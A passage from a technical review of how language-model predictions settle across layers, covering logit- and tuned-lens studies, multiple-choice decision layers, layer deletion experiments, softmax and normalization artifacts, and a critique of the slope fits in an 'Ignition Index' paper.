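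The figure for determiners can be read another way. If early layers rank "the" first for almost any prompt, the measure records an early arrival whenever the output turns out to be "the", whether or not the model has worked anything out. Gupta and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe function words as belonging to the initial guessing stage. They also repeated the analysis using the last time the word crossed into the top ranks and found the same pattern. That accounts for words that left the top ranks and came back, but not for a default guess that was right all along.

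Their results on factual questions are harder to attribute to word frequency, because few of the answers are common words. Using only questions that the models answered correctly, they compared answers of different lengths. One-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. When the answer took several tokens, the first of them reached the top rank at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens did so at around layers 27, 20 and 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict, as "City" is after "New York". The depth at which a prediction settles therefore depends heavily on what the preceding tokens have determined, even within a single answer.

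### Multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice questions give the clearest cases of abrupt settling. Gupta and colleagues found that the model first moves all the valid answer letters into the top ranks, usually within the first half of the layers, and chooses between them later. But on exam questions, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

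Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, studied the choice itself in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 questions from each of four datasets, decoded every layer with the logit lens, and ranked the four answer letters against each other. They then averaged, over all the questions in a dataset, the rank of the letter that the model eventually chose. If $\bar{r}_\ell$ is that average at layer $\ell$, the "hard decision layer" is the one with the largest single fall:

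$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell \big[\bar{r}_{\ell-1} - \bar{r}_\ell\big].$$

(The formula they print has the two terms the other way round, but their description and results fit this version.) A rank of 1 means that the letter leads on every question, and random ordering gives an average of 2.5. These are the results for three of the models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions:

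| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy | Average rank, before and at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42, 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 2.54, 1.52 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 2.45, 1.73 |

In Qwen, almost the whole change happens in one layer. In Llama and Granite, the prediction continues to change substantially after the largest step. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam dataset, Llama's eventual choice still had an average rank of 1.97 at its decision layer, so the prediction had not yet settled. Every model has a decision layer by definition, because one of the falls has to be the largest. To show that a prediction settles abruptly, that fall must be large compared with those at neighbouring layers. The evidence for this is strong for Qwen and mixed for Llama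 and Granite.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the decision layer as a natural property of the architecture. In support of this, the layer did not move when they fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions, or when they offered three or five options instead of four. But on graduate-level science questions it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. It was also less distinct when the options had roman numerals instead of letters or ordinary digits, so the format of the task has some effect.

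The logit lens may also make the jump in accuracy look larger than it is. Accuracy before the decision layer was close to chance (25%), but the models may already have chosen an answer in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode.

The tuned lens shows abrupt rises too, so the logit lens can't fully explain them. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens on five models and 11 question datasets. For each model, they plotted the average probability of the letter it finally chose, counting only the probability that went to the answer letters. In every model, the curve rose steeply at some point and stayed high.

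They mainly wanted to know whether a model takes more layers to settle when it is unsure. They treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones and compared them with right answers. The two curves rose at the same layers, but the one for wrong answers levelled off lower. The commitment layers were also distributed similarly, with peaks at the same depths.

Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. Of the 85 correlations that Kim and colleagues list between being wrong and a later commitment layer, 81 are positive and 58 are below 0.3, though their text gives somewhat different shares, 97% and 80%. At a correlation of 0.3, one variable accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The gap between right and wrong answers was wider on datasets that a model was good at, but this trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models, and the larger models didn't show it.

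A wrong answer is a rough stand-in for uncertainty, because a model can be confidently mistaken or guess correctly, and both would shrink any real difference. Kim and colleagues call for tests with graded levels of uncertainty. Still, the shared depth suggests that the models learned to choose between the options at particular layers, rather than whenever the evidence for one option becomes strong enough.

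*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It compares truthful and hallucinated words in the output of three models that describe images, and reports that the models commit to truthful words earlier. But it uses a different measure. For each layer, it adds up the probabilities of the final layer's top candidates, typically 20 to 80 of them, and this sum was higher for truthful words from about layer 20 to layer 30. A model can be less confident along the way and still switch to its final answer at the same layer. Kim and colleagues' curves for right and wrong answers show something like this, rising together to different heights.

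### Deleting and swapping layers

The results so far all depend on a lens or a probe. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, instead altered the models. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so the vectors from the layer before it went straight to the layer after it. In the other they swapped two adjacent layers, running layer $\ell + 1$ before layer $\ell$. They ran both experiments at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which had 12 to 48 layers, and measured how much the output changed on a million tokens of text.

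The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers kept more. The middle layers were the most robust. Swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations can run in either order.

The first and last layers behaved differently. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, spreading probability thinly over many words. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in the Pythia models but left GPT-2's predictions largely intact.

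For most tokens, deleting a single middle layer usually doesn't change the output, which suggests that a typical prediction doesn't depend on one decisive layer. The layers may still do more than this result implies, because later components can partly compensate for a missing one, as work cited by Lad and colleagues has found. The results are also averages over many kinds of token, so one layer may matter much more for a particular fact, such as the capital of Poland.

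From these results, and from measurements of individual components, Lad and colleagues propose that models work through four stages:

1. Detokenization. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in an early layer connects the last piece of a four-token word to the first piece.
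2. Feature engineering. Up to about the middle of the model, layers build up information about the context, such as facts about the people or places mentioned. Probes trained on these layers get steadily better at extracting such information, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling. From about the midpoint, the model turns this information into candidates for the next token. "Prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, appear around here in 11 models and are most common at about 85% of the depth.
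4. Residual sharpening. In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The MLP blocks also make their largest changes to the residual stream near the end.

In ensembling, many neurons each contribute a little to a prediction. To test for this, Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to judge from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used a group of neurons outperformed those that used any single neuron, and some did better than the model itself. A prediction built this way doesn't need any one neuron to trigger it.

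They warn that the borders between stages are "fuzzy" and that a model can be in more than one stage at once. The borders also differ in how well the evidence supports them:

- The border after the first layer is sharp. Deleting the first layer is disastrous and deleting a middle one is mild, and this contrast doesn't depend on any lens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, so the border is about preparing the input and has little to do with settling on an answer.
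- The border between the first two stages is gradual. Early attention is more local than later attention, but no particular layer marks the change.
- The border near the midpoint is the one Lad and colleagues call a "phase transition". In their plots, the divergence between the decoded prediction and the final one begins to fall there, and it goes on falling through the second half. That is a change of slope, a weaker thing than a jump. They measured it with the logit lens, and the fall was steeper and smoother in the GPT-2 and Phi models than in Pythia.
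- The border before the last layer is sharp in Pythia, where swapping the last two layers breaks the model. It is much less so in GPT-2.

The long flat stretch before the midpoint might also be an artifact of the logit lens, which does worst in early layers. But the tuned lens also shows a flat stretch in GPT-2 Small, with accuracy rising only from 9.0% to 12.6% between layers 0 and 4. The flat stretch therefore seems to be real in that model, though it ends before the midpoint.

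### The workspace band

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also divides the layers into bands, using the Jacobian lens on Claude models. On its scale from 0 to 100, Gurnee and colleagues' sensory band runs to about layer 38, their workspace band from there to about 92, and their motor band to the end. The workspace band is where they find word-like contents that are neither copies of the input nor predictions of the next token.

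They located the borders with several measurements:

- Similarity between layers. They compared how the lens directions for different words relate to each other at each pair of layers. The comparison showed three blocks of similar layers, a long one in the middle and shorter ones at either end.
- Concentration. After the noisy first third of the layers, a few tokens stand out in the lens scores, until the effect weakens again in the last few layers.
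- Persistence. From about the same depth, the top word at one position tends to stay on top at nearby positions. In the final layers, where each position has its own next token to predict, this tendency falls back towards chance.
- Occupancy. The number of lens directions that are active above chance is close to zero in the first third and then rises to a plateau of about 25.
- Match with the output. The share of positions where a top lens token matches the model's predicted next token is near zero early on. It ticks up at the start of the workspace band, rises slowly through it, and then jumps steeply in the last few layers.

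The last of these comes closest to a measure of settling, but the Jacobian lens tracks next-token predictions poorly, and any lens has to agree with the output near the end. The steep rise therefore doesn't show when the model determined the token, which could have been much earlier. For many tokens, a commitment layer computed from this lens would fall in the last few layers regardless of when the computation behind them finished.

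The last band begins at about the same depth as Lad and colleagues' residual sharpening stage. In their models, prediction neurons become rarer after about 90% of the depth. The earlier borders agree less well, since the workspace begins at 38% and prediction ensembling at around 50%. There's no strong reason to expect them to match, because the models are different and the workspace border marks where readable concepts appear, while the ensembling border marks where progress towards the next token begins.

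Gurnee and colleagues give two warnings about how sharp these borders look. One is that every measurement in the list comes from the same lens, so the empty first third could mean that the early layers hold no word-like contents or that the lens fails to find them. If the lens fails, the border at layer 38 would mark where it starts working, and part of the workspace could lie earlier. They offer one piece of evidence that the border is real, an experiment on ambiguous inputs that includes a measurement made without the lens and shows a change at about the same depth.

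They also warn that sampling the layers exaggerates the sharpness. They analysed 25 evenly spaced layers, so neighbouring readings are about four points apart on the scale from 0 to 100. In a model with 96 layers, a transition spread over four layers could fit between two readings and look like a single step. They add that the transition is more gradual in some of the models, and that the blocks sometimes contain smaller blocks.

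## How gradual computation can look abrupt

Reading only some of a model's layers can make a transition look sharper than it is. The decoding step can have the same effect even when researchers read every layer. The argument has three premises:

1. Each layer adds an update to the vector, so the vector at any depth is a sum.
2. The updates that favour the eventual word come from many layers, and no single update dominates.
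3. A lens applies a nonlinear function to the sum. It normalizes the vector, converts scores to probabilities, and often keeps only the top-ranked word.

If all three premises hold, the decoded prediction can jump at a layer whose update is no larger than its neighbours'. The first and third follow from how transformers and lenses work. The second is empirical and could hold for one prompt but not another, because a single layer can add a very large update.

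The logit margin makes the addition visible. Suppose that normalization multiplies every vector by the same factor $s$, and let $F_k$ be the update that layer $k$ adds. The margin between tokens $a$ and $b$ in the vector entering layer $\ell$ is then

$$m_\ell = s\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot x_0 + \sum_{k<\ell} s\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot F_k(x_k).$$

The margin is a running total to which each layer adds one term. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses the same kind of decomposition to study what individual attention and MLP blocks contribute to the output.

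### The same step at every layer

Suppose a 12-layer model can only predict "tea" or "coffee". The margin $m$ in favour of "tea" starts at −6 and rises by exactly 1 at each layer, ending at +6. The probability of "tea" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

| Layers completed | Logit margin | Probability of "tea" (%) | Gain over the last two layers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25 | |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
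| 4 | −2 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| 8 | +2 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| 10 | +4 | 98.2 | 10.1 |
| 12 | +6 | 99.75 | 1.6 |

The four middle layers contribute about 76 of the 99.5 percentage points. The probability changes with the margin at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. The same update therefore raises the probability by 0.4 points at the first layer and by 23 points at layer 7.

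The top token is an even coarser measure. It changes at layer 7, when the margin first becomes positive, regardless of the slope. If every margin in the table were a tenth as large, the probability would rise only from 35% to 65%, but the commitment layer would still be 7.

A real vocabulary complicates this further, because each word competes with tens of thousands of others. Suppose all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens start with equal scores and each layer adds 1 to the score of "tea". "Tea" is the top token after the first layer, but its probability is still below 6% after eight layers, then reaches 30% after ten and 76% after twelve. Judged by the top token, the prediction forms at the first layer. Judged by probability, it forms near the last, although the score rose by the same amount at every layer. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern in some induction tasks, where a model has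 to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The decoded distribution can stay flat through the early and middle layers and then converge in the last few. Either a steady rise in one token's score or a late burst would produce this pattern.

Published plots often can't distinguish gradual computation from abrupt computation. According to *PatchLens* (2026), researchers conventionally show logit-lens results as a grid with the top token and one number in each cell, which may be a probability, a rank or an entropy. A plot in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how probabilities can mislead. It traces the probability of a target word through a model's 28 layers, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The curves stay near zero up to layer 21, which the paper takes to mean that the model has not yet "decided" on any token. But a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% would look flat on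 this plot, even though it increases the log-odds by 4.6, so much of the computation could have happened in those layers.

The results in later layers are harder to attribute to softmax. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model followed the instruction, but it kept rising when the model failed. Softmax can exaggerate a difference between two groups of scores, but it can't make their probabilities move in opposite directions if the scores move together.

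### Normalization, vector length and confidence

Before the unembedding, normalization subtracts the vector's mean, though some versions skip this step, and divides by its standard deviation, $\sigma$. Dividing every score by the same positive number changes the margins between them but not which is highest, leaving aside a constant that some versions add afterwards. If a vector doubles in size without gaining any evidence about "tea" and "coffee", a margin of 4 falls to 2 and the probability falls from 98% to 88%.

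Normalization can also make a steady change look S-shaped. Suppose the part of the vector that separates the two words grows steadily from −6 to +6 over 12 layers, and everything else in the vector has a constant length of 3. After division by the total length, 62% of the change in the margin falls in the middle four layers, compared with 33% before. The effect is probably much weaker in real models, where the difference between two words is a small part of a very long vector. Still, a plot of margins removes the distortion from softmax but leaves some from normalization.

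Vectors get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. A later layer has to add a vector of about that length to overwrite the sum. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The vector grew rapidly, and the size of the updates relative to it dropped sharply near the middle of the network, then rose again in the last few layers.

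This growth helps explain why predictions settle at all. An update of a given size is less likely to change the top word when the vector is long. This isn't only an effect of the lens, because the later layers also receive normalized vectors.

Vector length is less likely to explain why predictions settle more abruptly for some prompts than for others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured vector lengths in seven models, using 40 prompts for each, and found that they varied little from prompt to prompt at a given layer. If the prediction for one prompt settles in a single layer and the prediction for another takes ten, the difference probably lies in the vectors' directions.

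Some late components adjust confidence without affecting the choice of word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layers of GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B. They write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. This barely changes any token's score directly, but it lengthens the residual stream vector, so normalization shrinks all the scores together. A probability curve can therefore move noticeably at the last layer after the model's choice of word is fixed.

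Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing layer normalization from GPT-2 models. They replaced the varying $\sigma$ with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement. They disabled three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium by holding their inputs at the average value. This made predictions worse in the original model but did not change them in the modified one, so the neurons' effect depends on normalization. The model without normalization was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

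Their other experiment measured the error from assuming a fixed scaling factor, as the equation for the margin does. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they calculated the head's contribution to the correct token's score under that assumption, then compared it with the actual change in the score when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalized again. The two differed by 49% of the typical effect (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%). In the version without normalization, the two matched exactly. The running total is therefore only approximate in an ordinary model, and can be very inaccurate for a single head.

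Predictions can also appear to jump because early layers don't match the unembedding. The logit lens favours some words regardless of the prompt, which can hide information that is already there. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2. For each prompt alone, the logit lens gives common function words at every layer. Subtracting one prompt's vector from the other's removes what they share, and the difference decodes to words such as "fried" and "crispy" from layer 8 onwards. Someone who used only the ordinary lens could easily conclude that the model hadn't yet understood "hot dog" as food.

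Using the same matrix to embed and decode tokens can by itself make a model appear to switch from repeating the input to predicting the next word. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied the lenses to Mamba, a model that replaces attention with a running memory of the text. Mamba uses one matrix for both steps, so its early layers decode to the input tokens.

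### Evidence that predictions build up by addition

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked inside Pythia 2.8B as it completed prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution to the answer:

- Some attention heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". They do this even when the question is about something else. One such head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
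- Other heads read mainly from "country" and raise the scores of many countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both places and do some of each.
- The MLP blocks raise the scores of many countries and do not particularly favour the right one.

Most of these contributions can't produce the answer alone. "Italy" wins because it is the word that they all promote.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the score for "false" is always 1.5. For the number 12, the margin of "true" over "false" goes from −1.5 to −0.5 to +0.5. The two circuits contribute equally, but the answer flips only when the second one runs. If they ran in the opposite order, the other circuit would look decisive.

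This is good evidence that several components contribute to recalling a fact. It is weaker evidence that the margin rises gradually with depth, because the analysis adds up contributions from the whole model, and the important heads could all be in neighbouring layers. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small, handwritten set of facts, kept only those where the right answer ranked in the top ten, and treated normalization as a simple scaling factor.

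Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia 410M turns the vector. The first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between turned it by similar, smaller angles, resembling an idealized path with turns of 0.45 radians (about 26 degrees). For the other 0.4%, the vector stopped changing early, and the ones that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so a deeper model seems to spread the computation over more steps.

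Updates from neighbouring layers were also only weakly correlated. Liu and colleagues think the layers behave like repeated noisy estimates of the same transformation, whose errors partly cancel when added together. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same statistics, that angles don't show what any one layer does, and that the layers may form groups with different functions. In Pythia 12B, they corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about its location and restored one vector at a time to see which ones brought back the answer, "Seattle". Two groups of layers stood out, one that combined the words of the name and a later one that extracted the city.

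Liu and colleagues' findings support the second premise for the vector as a whole but don't establish it for a particular margin. A vector with a thousand components could turn by the same angle at every layer even if the component that separates "Warsaw" from "Poland" changed at only one layer. Because the vector makes a large turn at the last layer, some abrupt changes there could also be real.

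Csordás and colleagues partly filled this gap by skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measuring how much the updates from later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later updates much more than skipping one in the second half, although the late layers still mattered for the output. We would expect this if the late layers made largely separate contributions to a sum.

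Agreement between the logit lens's top five words and the model's final top five rose sharply at around the depth where the updates became relatively small. That fits the read-out argument, but the evidence comes from only ten prompts. Not every change in the network was gradual, though. Before the midpoint, updates tended to point against the existing vector, and afterward they pointed partly along it. Softmax can't have caused this shift, because the measurement doesn't use softmax. The shift need not sharpen a prediction either, since the part of an update that points along the vector only makes it longer, and normalization removes the extra length.

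### Smooth averages of abrupt changes

Averaging produces the opposite error by making abrupt changes look gradual. If 12 tokens each jump from 0 to 100% probability in a single layer, each in a different one of 12 consecutive layers, their average probability rises in a straight line by 8.3 points per layer.

Some of the best-known evidence of gradual prediction comes from perplexity averaged over a large amount of text, so it is compatible with abrupt changes in individual tokens. Belrose and colleagues describe tuned-lens predictions as tending to "converge smoothly", with lower perplexity at each successive layer, and Paulo and colleagues found the same steady decrease in the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV.

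Averaging can hide abrupt rises in individual probabilities but can't create them. If an average probability rises by 60 points between two layers, at least one of the individual probabilities must have risen by 60 or more. The steep average curves that Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice answers therefore show that many individual probabilities rose steeply at similar depths, but not that the margins rose steeply too.

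Individual trajectories can also be much less orderly than their mean. Fedzechkina and colleagues plotted the average probability of "yes" at each layer as three models answered questions about images, and counted how often the top answer switched between "yes" and "no" from one layer to the next. The answers fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before converging, and switched more often when the images were noisier or the object was less prominent. As in the vowel experiment, an average of 50% could mean that the model is undecided on each question or that its answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no". The count of switches helps to distinguish these cases.

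### Tests for a read-out artifact

Four tests help to distinguish a jump in the read-out from a jump in the computation.

| Test | Jump in the read-out only | Jump in the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the logit margin, with the normalization scale held fixed | The margin rises steadily through the flip | The margin jumps at the flip |
| Change the lens | The jump shrinks or moves | The jump stays at the same depth |
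| Look at single tokens | Individual margins are gradual | Individual margins jump, even if their average is smooth |
| Remove one layer's update | The layer matters about as much as its neighbours | The prediction's lead largely disappears |

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes a margin at every layer by subtracting the strongest rival's score from the correct answer's. It then compares the sizes of the attention and MLP updates to see where growth in the margin comes from. The strongest rival can change from layer to layer, which puts a bend in the margin curve. Following a fixed pair of tokens avoids this.

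The closest published test of the softmax argument looks at training steps rather than layers. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) describes training five models on ten sentences in which the model had to choose between the right word and a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". The researchers tracked the right word's lead in probability, adjusted for the similarity of the two words' embeddings. On some sentences, this measure jumped within a single training step. To check whether the embeddings had suddenly reorganized, they repeated the training with the embeddings frozen, and jumps still occurred. They conclude that the discontinuity lies "entirely in the softmax readout".

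The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Freezing the embeddings stops them from changing, but training still altered the vectors fed to softmax, so the logit margin itself could have jumped. With frozen embeddings, all ten sentences still showed a jump in Llama 3.2 1B, but none did in SmolLM-360M, and Prakash and Dontabhaktuni have not tested an explanation for the difference.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues for a real transition during training because several continuous measures changed at around the same time in all five training runs. For example, the average length of correctly spelled words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. This agreement supports a real transition only if the measures don't share a read-out. The models' loss stayed smooth throughout, which is also what we would expect if a sharp output step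 made gradual learning look abrupt.

In GPT-2 Small, most of the late rise in accuracy remained after switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens, which is a useful start on testing the effect of changing the lens. The tuned lens gives a smoother curve, but that curve isn't necessarily more accurate, because the tuned lens can predict what later layers will compute. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) has a cleaner design. It holds a model's final vector fixed, decodes it with unembeddings from other stages of training, and compares the results with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the vectors. If the probe finds an answer that the model's own unembedding misses, the information was present before the model could express it. The same design would work across layers.

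Removing a layer is the most direct test of whether it produced the rise alone. In the tea example, removing any one layer leaves a margin of 5 and a probability of 99.3%. If a single layer had supplied the whole rise of 12, removing it would leave a probability of 0.25%. Normalization complicates this test as well. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing one head from the last layer of Pythia 160M shortened the vector by around 5%. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining contributions count for slightly more, which hides some of the effect of the removal.

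No published study appears to have run all four tests on the same predictions. The abrupt multiple-choice results for Qwen3 4B would be a good place to start, because they are based on the ranks of the answer letters, which don't show how far the chosen letter led. Measuring the margins at layers 24 and 25, using a second lens, and running the model without layer 25 would do much to show whether the answer is determined at those layers. The GPT-2 models without layer normalization would allow a cleaner test, because their margins are exact running totals. Baroni and colleagues used these models to study attribution methods and confidence, but did not examine how sharply the models' predictions settle.

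## Steepness across layers and steepness across input strength

If those tests showed that the chosen letter's margin in Qwen jumps at one layer, the jump would be a real feature of the model's computation. It still wouldn't match what Del Cul and colleagues measured in the masking experiment, because they varied the stimulus, whereas a plot of one prompt's prediction against depth varies only the layer.

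### Two curves from one set of measurements

Let $r(\ell, s)$ be the response at layer $\ell$ to an input of strength $s$. Holding $s$ fixed and moving through the layers gives one curve, and holding $\ell$ fixed and strengthening the input gives another. One curve can be steep while the other is gradual, as two invented 12-layer networks show. In network A, the response is zero up to layer 6 and equal to the input strength from layer 7 on. In network B, the response grows evenly with depth, but only if the input strength is above 0.5.

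| Network and input strength | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strength 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, strength 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, strength 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, strength 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Network B is closer to ignition than network A because its response has a threshold in input strength, even though it builds up gradually across layers. Network A settles abruptly across layers but has no such threshold.

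The brain evidence shows how the response at each stage of processing changes with input strength. In the masking experiment, only the P3 followed the S-shape of the volunteers' reports. Del Cul and colleagues tested for this shape by checking whether a wave grew more between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds than over the two neighbouring intervals combined. The N2, the wave before the P3, did not meet this criterion, and the difference between the two waves was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The equivalent finding in a transformer would be a response that rises smoothly with input strength in early layers and switches at a threshold in later ones.

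Language models can have such thresholds. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the vectors $A$ and $B$ that the two prompts produced at the last position after the first layer. They ran the rest of the model on the mixture $A + \alpha(B - A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final vector moved from its value at $\alpha = 0$. For dissimilar prompts, the final vector barely moved at first as $\alpha$ increased, then jumped, then barely moved again. For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in "mist" and "dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate.

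They repeated this on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. In models with random weights, the curve was close to a straight line. Since they measured the vector before the unembedding and softmax, those steps can't have produced the jump. They report similar results for several other model families, though not for Gemma.

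These models have no loops, so a threshold over input strength doesn't require loops. But the threshold did depend on loops in the simulation in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*. With the top-down connections disabled, ignition failed, and the activity lasted in proportion to the stimulus. The same kind of curve can therefore come from different mechanisms, and finding it in a language model would support only the first of the four claims that "ignition" covers.

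### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, set out to measure the theory's all-or-none prediction in language models, and the method shows how easily the two curves get mixed up. He tested nine standard transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families, two Mamba models, and Huginn, a model that repeats the same block of layers. (He also applied the index across Huginn's repetitions.)

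He trained a separate linear probe for each layer on the vector at the last token. Five of the seven tasks were to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, each testing one rule, such as subject-verb agreement. Another concerned the named entities in a sentence, and the last was to identify the grammatical role of a verb's subject from ten options.

He also varied the input strength, using values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At strength $s$, each content word had a probability of $1 - s$ of being replaced with a blank token, so a strength of 1 left the sentence intact and a strength of 0 blanked out all its content words. Each model therefore had 42 accuracy curves, one for each combination of task and strength.

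To each curve he fitted a four-parameter logistic function:

$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell - \ell_0)}}.$$

The parameters are the accuracy before the rise, the accuracy after it, the layer $\ell_0$ where the rise is half complete, and the slope $\beta$. The Ignition Index is $\beta$ averaged over tasks and input strengths. Accuracy takes $\ln(81)/\beta$, or about $4.39/\beta$, layers to rise from 10% to 90% of its range.

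The paper's abstract describes the fit as a function of input strength, but the variable in the equation is the layer, and input strength stays fixed within each fit. Rahbar defends using depth in place of stimulus strength on the grounds that the equation has the same form as the brain's threshold curve. However, an S-shaped function can describe almost anything that rises and levels off, so sharing a formula doesn't make the two slopes comparable. Network A would score very high on this index, and network B very low.

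He reports a mean slope of 130.0 for the standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, and takes the gap as support for the idea that attention produces ignition-like transitions by moving information between all positions. In a control with randomly shuffled labels, the mean slope was 11.8, compared with 113.1 with the real labels.

### Slopes too steep for layers to resolve

A slope of 130 means a transition 0.03 layers wide by the paper's formula. Models have only whole-numbered layers, so no measurement could show a transition that narrow.

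When a rise is complete within a layer or two, the data set a minimum for the slope but no maximum, and the reported value depends largely on where the fitting program stopped. If the midpoint lies halfway between layers 7 and 8, a curve with a slope of 20 has completed 0.005% of its rise at layer 7 and 99.995% at layer 8. Slopes of 130 and 300 give practically the same values, and the differences are too small to detect because accuracy measured on 2,000 sentences has a standard error of around one percentage point. A layer partway up the rise doesn't settle the slope either, because a slope of 10 with the midpoint 0.1 layers below that layer puts it at 73% of the rise, and so does a slope of 100 with the midpoint 0.01 layers below.

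Rahbar capped the slope at 300, and 116 of the 504 fits hit the cap. He reports that most of these were at strengths of 0.2 or below, where the probes were near chance and the fit was degenerate, and that in some others the transition was extremely abrupt. So a very high slope can mean either a sharp rise or no clear rise. His counts imply that 94 of the 378 fits for the standard transformers hit the cap. At 300 each, these account for more than half of the average slope of 130.

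He repeated the comparison without the capped fits. The averages fell to 77.2 for the standard transformers and 36.4 for Mamba, and he concluded from the larger ratio (2.12 instead of 1.89) that the gap isn't an artifact of fitting. But he excluded only the fits that reached exactly 300. A fit that stopped at 250 stays in, although a slope of 300 would fit the data about as well, and a slope of 77.2 still means a width of 0.06 layers.

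The widths in the paper's results table are very different from those the formula gives:

| Model | Layers | Mean slope | Width from the formula (layers) | Width listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 104.7 | 0.04 | 9.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 147.9 | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 135.3 | 0.03 | 31.4 |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 60.5 | 0.07 | 8.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 173.1 | 0.03 | 16.6 |
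| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 175.7 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 157.9 | 0.03 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 204.0 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 183.6 | 0.02 | near-flat |
| Mamba 1.4B | 48 | 111.5 | 0.04 | near-flat |
| Mamba 2.8B | 64 | 78.9 | 0.06 | near-flat |

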